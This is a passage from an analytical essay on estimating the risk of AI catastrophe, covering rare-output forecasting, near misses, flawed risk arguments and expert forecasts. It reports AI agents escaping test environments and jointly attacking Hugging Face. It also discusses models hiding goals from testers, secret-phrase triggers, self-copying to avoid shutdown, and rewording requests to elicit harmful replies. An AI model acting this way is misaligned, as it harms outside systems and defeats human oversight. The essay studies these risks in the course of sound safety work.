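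A run counts as clean if nobody noticed a failure, even if one occurred. If the tester's checks catch only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. People cannot read three billion transcripts, so another AI system would have to do most of the checking, and its error rate would need to be extremely low. If the tester finds a failure and the developer retrains the model to fix it, the earlier runs are evidence about the old model rather than the retrained one.

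### What engineers learned from aircraft software

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago, when they began to put computers in control of aircraft. They wanted flight-critical systems to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to confirm such a figure by testing.

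At that rate, one copy of the system would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for a failure to 114 years. A single failure would still give only a rough estimate of the rate. Butler and Finelli noted that fault-tolerant computers were so expensive that engineers could rarely test more than ten.

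They also examined whether engineers could shorten testing by extrapolating from the way a program improves as its bugs are removed. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs. But the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across the six programs in the experiment, the time needed to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. AI developers who fix one successful attack after another face the same difficulty, because the attacks that remain are the hardest to find.

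Another proposal was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 runs, and fail independently, they will fail together once in ten billion runs. But to confirm that figure by testing, engineers would need 30 billion runs without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments could not justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for it were too weak.

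They did find an exception. If a system receives only one input a day and a tester can try one every tenth of a second, the test takes about 1.3 years. Real systems rarely meet these conditions, because those that run slowly usually have more to compute each time. Even for an AI system that made only one important decision a day, the tester would need millions of realistic situations.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, wrote that the reliability required of critical software was often near or beyond what engineers could achieve, and even more often beyond what they could demonstrate. A system may therefore be as safe as its makers claim even though no test can show it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical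 software, but also states that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Testing is good at ruling out common flaws, but confidence that a system has no rare ones must come mostly from what was known before the test. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that a system essentially never fails, but sees a 10% chance of a flaw that makes it fail once in ten million runs. Even with the flaw, a million runs would all be clean about 90% of the time, so a clean test of that length lowers the engineer's probability of the flaw only from 10% to 9.1%. If the flaw instead caused one failure in 100,000 runs, the same test result would almost rule it out.

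For aircraft software, that knowledge might include a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification, or many years of service by a nearly identical system. Both are much harder to obtain for a frontier model. Nobody has a full specification of what it should do in every conversation, and developers replace their models too quickly to build a long record for any of them.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

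A tester can learn more from each run by recording more than whether the model failed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each query was to produce a harmful reply, which they call its elicitation probability. A model may refuse a request for instructions on making chlorine gas and still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering it on another attempt.

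Jones and colleagues use the highest elicitation probabilities in the test to forecast what will happen with many more queries. Their method comes from extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. The researchers convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and assume that far enough into the tail, the highest score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

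In an invented example, the most dangerous of 100 queries has a 1 in 9 million probability of eliciting a harmful reply, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a 1 in 3,000 probability. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −16 and −8, so a tenfold increase in queries halves the logarithm. If the pattern continues, the logarithm will be −4 for 10,000 queries and −2 for 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of about 1 in 55 and 1 in 7. A tester who sampled one reply to each of the first 1,000 queries would probably have seen no harmful replies.

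To check the method, the researchers had an AI model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They based each forecast on 100 to 1,000 queries and compared it with the result for the most dangerous query among 10,000 to 90,000. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling any replies.

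The forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with a factor of about 250 for a simpler statistical method. They were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. Given the average error, some of the others must have been very wrong. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake here, and the forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

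The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply among up to 500,000 queries. This chance could be high even when no single query was especially dangerous, because many small probabilities added up. Forecasts based on 1,000 test queries were off by an average factor of about 20. In a smaller experiment that sampled real replies and checked them for useful instructions, the worst-query forecasts were off by an average factor of about 1.5.

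These errors are tolerable for deciding whether a failure is likely to appear soon after release, but too large to support a claim that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The forecasts also covered at most about a thousand times as many queries as the tests. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, since the line on a logarithmic chart would only need to be slightly longer, but nobody can check the line's shape that far out. If a model misbehaved only when a query contained a secret phrase, the ten highest scores in an ordinary test would show no sign of it. The method also assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, which will be false if attackers learn and adapt.

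### Sampling from a less safe copy

Estimating the probability that a query elicits any reply from a harmful category can take thousands of samples per query. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to reduce the number of samples by a factor of 10 to 20. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, then sampled from the altered model. To correct for the alteration, they weighted each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

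For example, suppose that a fifth of the altered model's replies are harmful, and that the original model is 2,000 times less likely to write each of them. A sample of 500 replies from the altered model contains about 100 harmful ones, each with a weight of 1/2,000. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000 for the original model. A tester who sampled 500 replies from the original model instead would have had a 95% chance of finding no harmful replies.

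Angell and colleagues tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely reply, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 attempts at each request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them. Small changes in wording also had large effects. For another model, Phi-4, rewording a request about how to spread xenophobic attitudes raised the estimated chance of a harmful reply from about 1 in a million to 19%. A tester who tried only the original wording would have badly underestimated the risk from people asking the same thing in other words.

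The researchers then used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the most dangerous query among the remaining 70%. The forecasts were accurate, but the task was easier than the one Jones and colleagues set themselves. The second group was only about 2.3 times as large as the first, and because the split was random, both would have contained rewordings of the same requests.

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average, but a particular estimate can be far too low if the original model has a way of causing harm that the altered one rarely uses. Angell and colleagues checked their results against 10,000 ordinary samples per query, which is too few to confirm the smallest estimates, such as one of 5 in a trillion. Their method also requires an AI judge that recognises harm and access to the model's parameters. They left to future work both multi-step conversations and models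 that reason before answering. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses a guided random walk through possible replies, but its experiments concern the readability of text from a model trained on simple stories.

### Estimating rare outputs from a model's internals

Some failures may be almost impossible to find by searching. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the example of a model that scrambles its input using SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function. Nobody could feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but anyone can easily estimate the probability of that output by treating the function's results as random. Wu and Hilton hoped that understanding a language model's internal computation would similarly let people estimate the probability of failures that nobody had seen.

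The researchers tested this idea on very small language models with one, two or four layers. The task was to estimate how often random text from a specified source would make a model choose a particular next token. The true probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, and the researchers found them by running each model about 4.3 billion times on each type of text. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, so for the rarest tokens it had to estimate probabilities about 15,000 times smaller than ordinary sampling could show with that many runs.

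Their main method based on internals records the model's activity just before it chooses a token and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. If an output requires an unusual first part and an unusual second part, each occurring once in 10,000 runs, the method can estimate their joint probability as 1 in 100 million even if no real record contains both. The estimate is wrong if the two parts are not independent, which is also a familiar weakness of risk models with several safeguards.

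The method beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling did better. Before scoring, however, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the known true probabilities, partly because many estimates were zero, which their scoring formula could not handle. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that an assessor with a real model would not know the true probabilities and so could not make this adjustment.

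Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison without it. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no examples and so estimated the probability as zero. The method of recombining internal records tended to overestimate probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

They also introduced a method that estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. Suppose one in ten internal states passes a first threshold on the way to the target output, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on. After nine stages, the estimated probability is one in a billion, although the method only had to measure events that happen one time in ten. At each stage, the method generates new states from a statistical approximation of the model's normal activity.

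This method had less tendency to overestimate, but its errors varied more from token to token. It usually did best when Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates and overestimates about equally, but the older method did best when they penalised underestimates heavily. An assessor of catastrophic risk would normally prefer an overestimate to an underestimate. But the typical spread of errors ranged from a factor of about 4 to more than 1,000 across the methods compared, so even a cautious method could leave the assessor with little idea of the true probability.

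The new method can also generate internal states that no real text would produce, and Parulekar and Liu describe its results as diagnostic evidence, not certification. Even their reference values were uncertain, because an event with a probability of one in a billion happens only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a standard error of 48% of the estimate.

A more ambitious approach uses no samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center, calculates a network's average output from its parameters. The method is more efficient than sampling for wide, simple networks with random parameters. It is unclear how well it will work on trained models, which get both their useful abilities and their dangerous flaws from training. None of these studies estimates the probability that an AI agent will carry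 out a long series of harmful actions, which is what an assessor of catastrophic risk would most like to know.

### Learning from near misses

Analysts can also study rare accidents through near misses, such as the precursors that the US nuclear regulator analyses. For each fault, they mark the failed parts in an event tree for the plant and calculate the chance that the remaining barriers would have failed too. The US programme counts an event as a precursor if the chance of core damage was at least 1 in a million. In 2002, for example, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold the pressure. Analysts estimated a chance of about 6 in 1,000 that this would have led to core damage.

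Adding up each near miss's chance of becoming an accident and dividing by the years of operation gives an estimated accident rate. If an industry has six near misses a year, each with a 1% chance of becoming an accident, the estimate is 0.06 accidents a year, or one every 17 years. One year without an accident would give only an upper bound of three a year by the rule of three, so the near misses are much more informative.

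The count of six is uncertain, since chance alone could make it three one year and ten the next. The 1% is usually even more uncertain. If the true probability is anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the accident rate is anywhere from 0.006 to 0.6 a year. Nuclear analysts can estimate this probability from equipment failure records, but they still rely on a risk model to do so. The sum also leaves out accidents that would start in a way that has not yet caused a near miss.

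The AI incidents of 2026 can supply some parts of such a calculation. They show that agents can escape test environments and attack outside systems, and they provide a few measurements of how long developers took to notice. This evidence helps estimate the rate of serious computer intrusions by AI agents, but the chance that one of these incidents would have become a catastrophe is much harder to calculate. After the agents broke into Hugging Face, analysts had no accepted event tree leading from stolen data to mass casualties or a lasting loss of control. One assessor could defend a chance of 1 in 100 and another 1 in a million, so their final estimates would differ by a factor of 10,000.

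Analysts also need to know how much AI use produced the incidents. Six escapes in ten million agent runs would imply a rate 1,000 times higher than six in ten billion. Nuclear regulators know how many hours each reactor has operated, but there is no public record of how many agents developers have run, for how long or with what access. It is also unclear how to count the incidents. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but they were working together, so counting them as 700 independent near misses would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

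The error from selective reporting depends on how serious the undisclosed incidents are. Suppose developers disclose six near misses a year and withhold 24 others. If each of the 30 had a 1% chance of becoming an accident, the true accident rate would be five times the estimate. But the undisclosed incidents may be mostly minor. If each of those had a 0.1% chance, they would add 0.024 accidents a year to the original 0.06, an increase of 40%. The error would be much larger if companies hid their worst incidents or never noticed them. OpenAI traced the July attack to its own agents only after Hugging Face had disclosed it, so a list of incidents that developers detect themselves would probably be incomplete.

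Developers also change their systems after an incident. OpenAI improved its monitoring after the July attack, which should make a repeat less likely, but newer models may be better at getting around it. The past rate of incidents could therefore be too high or too low an estimate for the next model. Testing whether a fix worked also requires a long period of observation. To show that improvements had cut six escapes a year to fewer than 0.6, a developer would need five years without an escape, at the same level of use and with models no better at escaping.

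## The chance that the assessment itself is wrong

Neither tests nor near misses can yet show that an AI catastrophe is extremely unlikely, so a developer who claims this has to rely partly on argument. Physicists likewise relied on arguments to conclude that particle colliders would not destroy the Earth and that the first atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Any such argument may contain a mistake, and the chance of a mistake can be far larger than the probability of catastrophe estimated from it.

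### What a reported probability leaves out

Suppose a team of scientists reports that some catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues in four steps that readers should not simply adopt that figure.

1. The figure is conditional. It is the probability of the catastrophe if the team's argument is sound. The team can allow for errors in parts of the argument, but allowing for the failure of the whole would take a further argument, which could also fail.
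2. The argument may be unsound. Among a billion arguments that look watertight, many would have hidden flaws, so the chance of a flaw in this one is probably much higher than one in a billion.
3. If the argument is flawed, the catastrophe may still be unlikely, but the team has lost its reason for putting the probability as low as one in a billion.
4. The overall probability must therefore cover both cases, each weighted by how likely it is.

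If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the last step is a standard rule of probability:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe (*X*) if its argument is sound (*A*). To illustrate the rest of the calculation, Ord and colleagues assume a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The first term, which covers a sound argument, is then just under one in a billion, and the second, which covers a flawed one, is one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe happened, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed.

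Even if the team had reported a risk of one in a trillion, or had said that the catastrophe was impossible, the total risk would still be about one in a million.

### Errors of theory, model and calculation

Risk analysts often divide uncertainty into uncertainty about the model and uncertainty about the numbers that go into it. Ord and colleagues consider this too crude because it leaves out plain mistakes and failures of the underlying theory. They ask whether the theory and the model are adequate, meaning accurate enough for the purpose, and whether the calculations are correct. To estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, an astronomer takes a theory of gravity, builds a model by deciding which planets to include and where everything is, and then does the calculations. Newton's theory of gravity is not exactly right, but it is accurate enough for many such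 problems.

Each kind of error has historical examples:

- **Theory.** In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's loss of heat to estimate its age at 20 to 40 million years. The true figure is about 4.5 billion. Nobody then knew about radioactive decay, which heats the Earth from within.
- **Model.** In 1954 the American nuclear test Castle Bravo released energy equal to 15 million tonnes of TNT, when its designers had predicted 4 to 8 million. They understood the relevant physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.
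- **Calculation.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because a contractor's software used imperial units where NASA's software expected metric ones.

An argument is sound if its theory (*T*), model (*M*) and calculations (*C*) are all good enough, so the chance that it is sound is P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C). With invented values of 99%, 95% and 98%, the product is about 92%, so an argument that looks strong at every stage still has an almost 8% chance of being flawed.

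Nobody has good statistics on errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues use error rates from other fields. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but one analysis estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this estimate as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted. For simple arithmetic, they use studies of hospitals, where staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1% to 2% of the time. Risk assessors have more time to check their work, so Ord and colleagues suggest an error rate of around 1 in 1,000 for each simple calculation.

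A physicist writing a safety report is not much like a hurried nurse, so the borrowed error rates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The argument would still hold, because it depends only on the chance of error being far above one in a billion, and none of the evidence suggests a rate anywhere near that low.

### The collider reports

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State in 2000, some people worried it might create strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could turn the whole planet into more of the same. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space all the time. If these produced dangerous strangelets, stars would absorb some and explode more often than astronomers observe. One influential analysis used this reasoning to put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation.

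Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that analysis. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. Even if the chance of disaster given a flawed analysis were only one in a million, the possibility of error would add three in a billion to the risk, which is more than the reported limit.

The safety case had a flaw. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. The Earth's survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because any observers in a much more dangerous universe would also see a long history without disaster. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year. The original conclusion held even though the argument for it was flawed,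 which is why the formula needs separate values for the chance of a flaw and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw.

In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, the legal scholar Johnson (2017) traces how the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, changed several times. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams showed that this one might, under certain assumptions. A 2003 CERN report then relied on Hawking radiation, a predicted but unobserved process that would make small black holes evaporate almost at once. After a pioneer of the theory questioned it in 2004, CERN commissioned new work.

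The result was a 2008 paper by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, which gave three successive arguments that the black holes would be harmless. The first was that several different theories imply they would evaporate. If that was wrong, a stable black hole would be dangerous only if it could quickly lose its electric charge, which current physics suggests it could not do. If that was wrong too, the black hole would either grow too slowly to matter within the Earth's lifetime, or grow so fast that black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

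The conclusion would fail only if all three arguments failed. As with layered safeguards, this would be very unlikely if their flaws were independent, but they probably aren't fully independent, since the same two physicists made all three arguments and the first two rely on current theories of black holes. The third argument adds more than another theoretical argument would, because it draws on observations of stars.

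Ord and colleagues thought the combination much stronger than any one argument, but still not conclusive. They reasoned that if the acceptable limit were 1,000 expected deaths, with 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety case were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They stressed that these numbers were illustrative, but they knew of no argument that the chance of disaster given a flaw was that low.

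Johnson goes further and suggests a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance that the assessment is wrong as a rough upper limit on the risk. The 1 in 10 comes from a study of *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, which found errors in about 11% of statistical results. Johnson misreports this as a share of articles, and the errors were mostly slips in rounding and copying. Using the figure as an upper limit also assumes that any error would make disaster certain. Johnson accepts that a flawed assessment would not mean the collider is dangerous, but the limit is too high to be much use.

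His evidence of bias is more troubling. All five members of the group that assessed the collider's safety in 2008 worked in CERN's theory division. John Ellis, a CERN physicist who worked on one of the safety reports, later called the reviews "a foregone conclusion". That attitude makes an undetected flaw more likely.

### Objections to the formula

Allowing for the chance that an argument is flawed moves a risk estimate towards whatever a person would believe without the argument. For very small estimates, that nearly always means upwards. Ord and colleagues argue that doubt is more likely to raise an estimate than to lower it, because an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion but can rise by vastly more. This reasoning works for tiny estimates but not for large ones. If a report puts a risk at 10%, and the risk would be 1% if its argument were flawed, a 10% chance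 of a flaw lowers the total to 9.1%.

Another complaint is that the problem never goes away, because every new argument might also be flawed. Ord and colleagues agree that some doubt always remains, but a second, independent argument can make it small compared with the stakes. That is a good answer where independent arguments exist. The complaint also applies to their own reasoning, but even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and that readers should take reports at face value, the one in a billion estimate would still rise to about one in ten million.

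A critic could also say that applying the formula would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that, with no plausible mechanism, holding the pencil is just as likely to end the world as dropping it, so the two risks cancel out. This answer works for pencils but would not excuse releasing an advanced AI model, because people have described plausible ways for that to cause a catastrophe.

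The most serious difficulty is that nobody knows how probable catastrophe is if the argument is flawed. In the first example, lowering that probability from one in a thousand to one in a million would reduce the total risk from about one in a million to two in a billion. Ord and colleagues concede that for the Large Hadron Collider "we really have very little idea" of the right value. They argue that crude values are enough to show that a reported figure is unreliable, and that an assessor can calculate how low the value would have to be for the activity to be safe. Both points are right, but neither provides a trustworthy replacement for the reported figure.

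The assessor can at least use the same definition of "flawed" when estimating the chance of a flaw and the risk given a flaw. If "flawed" includes every rounding error, flaws will be common but most will be harmless, so the risk given a flaw should be low. If it includes only errors that undermine the conclusion, flaws will be rarer, and the risk given a flaw should be close to what an informed person would have believed before reading the report.

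### Larger risks and a younger theory

Ord and colleagues developed the formula for cases where the reported risk is tiny. They note that when the reported risk is moderately high, accounting for a possible flaw in the argument may only change it from 10% to 10.001%. That is true if both a flaw and a catastrophe given a flaw are very unlikely, but perhaps neither is very unlikely for AI.

Suppose a developer estimates a 1% risk of catastrophe, but there is a 10% chance that the argument behind the estimate is flawed, and the risk is 10% if it is. The total risk is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.9%. Even though the reported risk was not tiny, the total is almost double it, and more than half of the total comes from the possibility of a flaw. The table varies the reported risk and keeps both 10% values fixed.

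| Reported risk | Risk after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1.0% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 28% |

With these values, the total cannot fall below 1%, however low the developer's own estimate is. More detailed modelling would help only if it made a flaw less likely. The developer could also reduce the harm a flaw would cause, for example by limiting what the model can do if the assessment turns out to be wrong.

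A 10% chance of a flaw may be too low. The collider physicists worked with theories that had passed many precise tests, and could check some of their conclusions against observations of stars. People assessing AI risk have no tested theory of how training gives a model its goals, when a model would hide them, or how its behaviour will change as it becomes more capable. Like Kelvin, they could be reasoning carefully from a theory that is missing something important. If the chance of a flaw were 30%, the total risk in the main example would be 3.7%. The 10% risk of catastrophe if there is a flaw is just as uncertain, and someone who thinks AI catastrophe very unlikely on general grounds would choose a much lower value.

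Developers can offer several arguments in case one is wrong, but arguments that share an assumption are not independent. A developer might say that a model performed poorly on tests of dangerous abilities, behaved well in simulated use and wrote nothing alarming in its reasoning. All three observations are reassuring only if the model was not hiding something from its testers.

Suppose two arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed. If they are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1%. But if half of each 10% comes from the same doubtful assumption, that chance is about 5.3%. As with safeguards that share a weakness, adding more arguments that rely on the same assumption would barely reduce the chance that all of them are flawed.

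An argument that the model lacks the access to do serious harm would add more, because it doesn't depend on the model being honest. Having another team repeat the work also helps. Ord and colleagues recommend this, along with a "red team" that tries to show that the danger is real. Repeating the work is better at catching arithmetic errors than at catching a faulty theory that both teams share.

### Igniting the atmosphere

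In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked colleagues in Berkeley whether an atomic bomb might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei would fuse. The energy released could fuse more nuclei, until the whole atmosphere burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, was worried enough to take a train to see his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, did the calculation. In a 1991 interview with Horgan, reported in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalled finding the reaction "incredibly unlikely". Emil Konopinski later made more detailed calculations, and Bethe said the matter was absolutely clear before the first bomb test in July 1945.

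Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that burning can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot air loses it as radiation. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation of these two rates in a secret report in 1946, a year after the test. They called the ratio of loss to production the "safety factor". This ratio fell at higher temperatures, but losses always exceeded production.

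When the physicists set off the first bomb, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The 1946 report used an estimate based on the size of the nuclei. In the 1950s, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the rate and found that fusion was less likely than the report had assumed. These measurements are better evidence for the report's argument than the fact that the atmosphere did not catch fire, because it probably would not have even if the risk had been 1 in 100.

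A cautious estimate of the fusion rate protects against error in that number, but not against a process that the model leaves out. Los Alamos designers overlooked such a process in Castle Bravo, nine years after the first test. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller accepted that some more complicated form of burning remained a distant possibility and called for further work.

Popular accounts often give a probability for this risk. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* traces the figure to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, which said Compton would go ahead only if the chance was below three in a million. Horgan gives Buck's figure as slightly less than one in three million, about nine times lower. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition was impossible. In the formula's terms, Bethe was claiming that P(X|A) was zero,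 but his argument could still have been flawed. He had good reason to think the chance of a flaw was small, since other able physicists had studied the problem and the electrical repulsion between nuclei was well understood. But he also said that Compton never saw his calculations, and the 1946 report stayed secret until the 1970s, so few outsiders could look for mistakes.

In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) warns that the bomb project differs in major ways from technologies such as AI. One of the largest differences for risk assessment is that the physicists had a specific mechanism to rule out, a ratio that decided the question, and an uncertain quantity that a laboratory could later measure. AI assessors face many possible mechanisms and have no comparable ratio to calculate. However, unlike the physicists, who worked in wartime secrecy, they can show their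 arguments to outside critics before the developer acts on them.

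## Expert judgement and alternatives to a single probability

AI assessors get many of their numbers by asking experts because, unlike the bomb physicists, they have no single calculation to rely on. Risk modellers ask experts to estimate the inputs to their calculations, and other researchers ask directly for the probability of a catastrophe. The direct answers range from about one in a thousand to one in five, even among people who have spent weeks discussing the question together.

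### How structured elicitation works

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining numerical judgements from specialists. It is meant to prevent errors common in ordinary meetings, where two people may disagree because they understood the question differently, and a junior member may agree with the chair to avoid an argument.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts give their estimates and reasons anonymously, without meeting. The organisers send everyone a summary of the answers and arguments, and the experts can then revise their estimates. Two or three rounds should remove most of the differences that came from misunderstanding, but they may also remove some real differences, because people tend to move towards a group average once they have seen it.

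Organisers can find out who is good at estimating by adding calibration questions, to which they know the answers and the experts do not. If they ask for ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time, an expert whose ranges contain it in nine cases out of ten is well calibrated, and one whose ranges contain it in only four is overconfident. In a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, an expert's weight depends on both calibration and how narrow the ranges are, since anyone can capture the true value by giving very wide ranges. If an expert with a weight of 0.8 puts a risk at 2%, and another with a weight of 0.2 puts it at 20%, the weighted average is 5.6%, compared with a simple average of 11%.

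Weighting experts by their performance on calibration questions is useful only if those questions resemble the real one. Weather forecasters are well calibrated partly because they learn every day whether it rained, and nobody gets that kind of feedback on catastrophes. Rare events also make poor tests of skill. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 0.1% chance and another gives each a 1% chance. The chance that none of them happens is 90% if the first forecaster is right and 37% if the second is. That result would therefore favour the first by only about 2.5 to 1, although their estimates differ by a factor of ten. Forecasts of AI catastrophe can't be tested even this well, because there aren't 100 similar cases.

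### A tournament that changed few minds

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, who wrote about it with the institute, the tournament had four stages and involved 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and about 3% among AI experts. Participants had incentives to explain their forecasts and persuade one another, but Karger and colleagues (2023) found in *Forecasting existential risks* that their beliefs barely converged.

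The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023 that brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk to find out why. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all subject experts, recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

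Participants who were skeptical of AI risk and participants who were concerned about it estimated the chance of an "existential catastrophe" from AI by 2100. The term meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a tiny world economy. The skeptics' median was initially 0.10% and the concerned group's was 25%, a 250-fold difference. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%, and the discussion contributed little to the change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had received from policymakers and the public since the release of GPT-4.

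The participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of their disagreement. They also largely agreed that AI would become powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But when the institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups' estimates of the chance that AI would cause severe harm, such as a halving of the population, within the next thousand years were fairly close, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

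The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived.

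The institute asked both groups to look for cruxes, questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could, for example, copy itself and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds, which is a reason not to count the members of each group as 11 independent opinions.

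### How the forecasts have turned out

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with events for 38 of the 172 questions. Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across that result and three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%.

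Both groups of forecasters expected clean hydrogen and carbon capture to advance faster than they did, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. That rule would do well in every year before a catastrophe but would not predict the catastrophe itself.

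If the superforecasters were wrong about the speed of AI progress, their 0.38% may be too low. Faster progress would mean AI could take over sooner, and the follow-up project suggests that much of the disagreement was about timing. But faster progress would not settle whether such a system would want to do harm or whether people could stop it. The institute also found correlations close to zero between forecasters' short-term accuracy and how worried they were about the long term. With so few questions resolved, this is a weak test, but for now it gives assessors no good reason to weight long-range estimates by short-range accuracy.

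### A panel with much higher numbers

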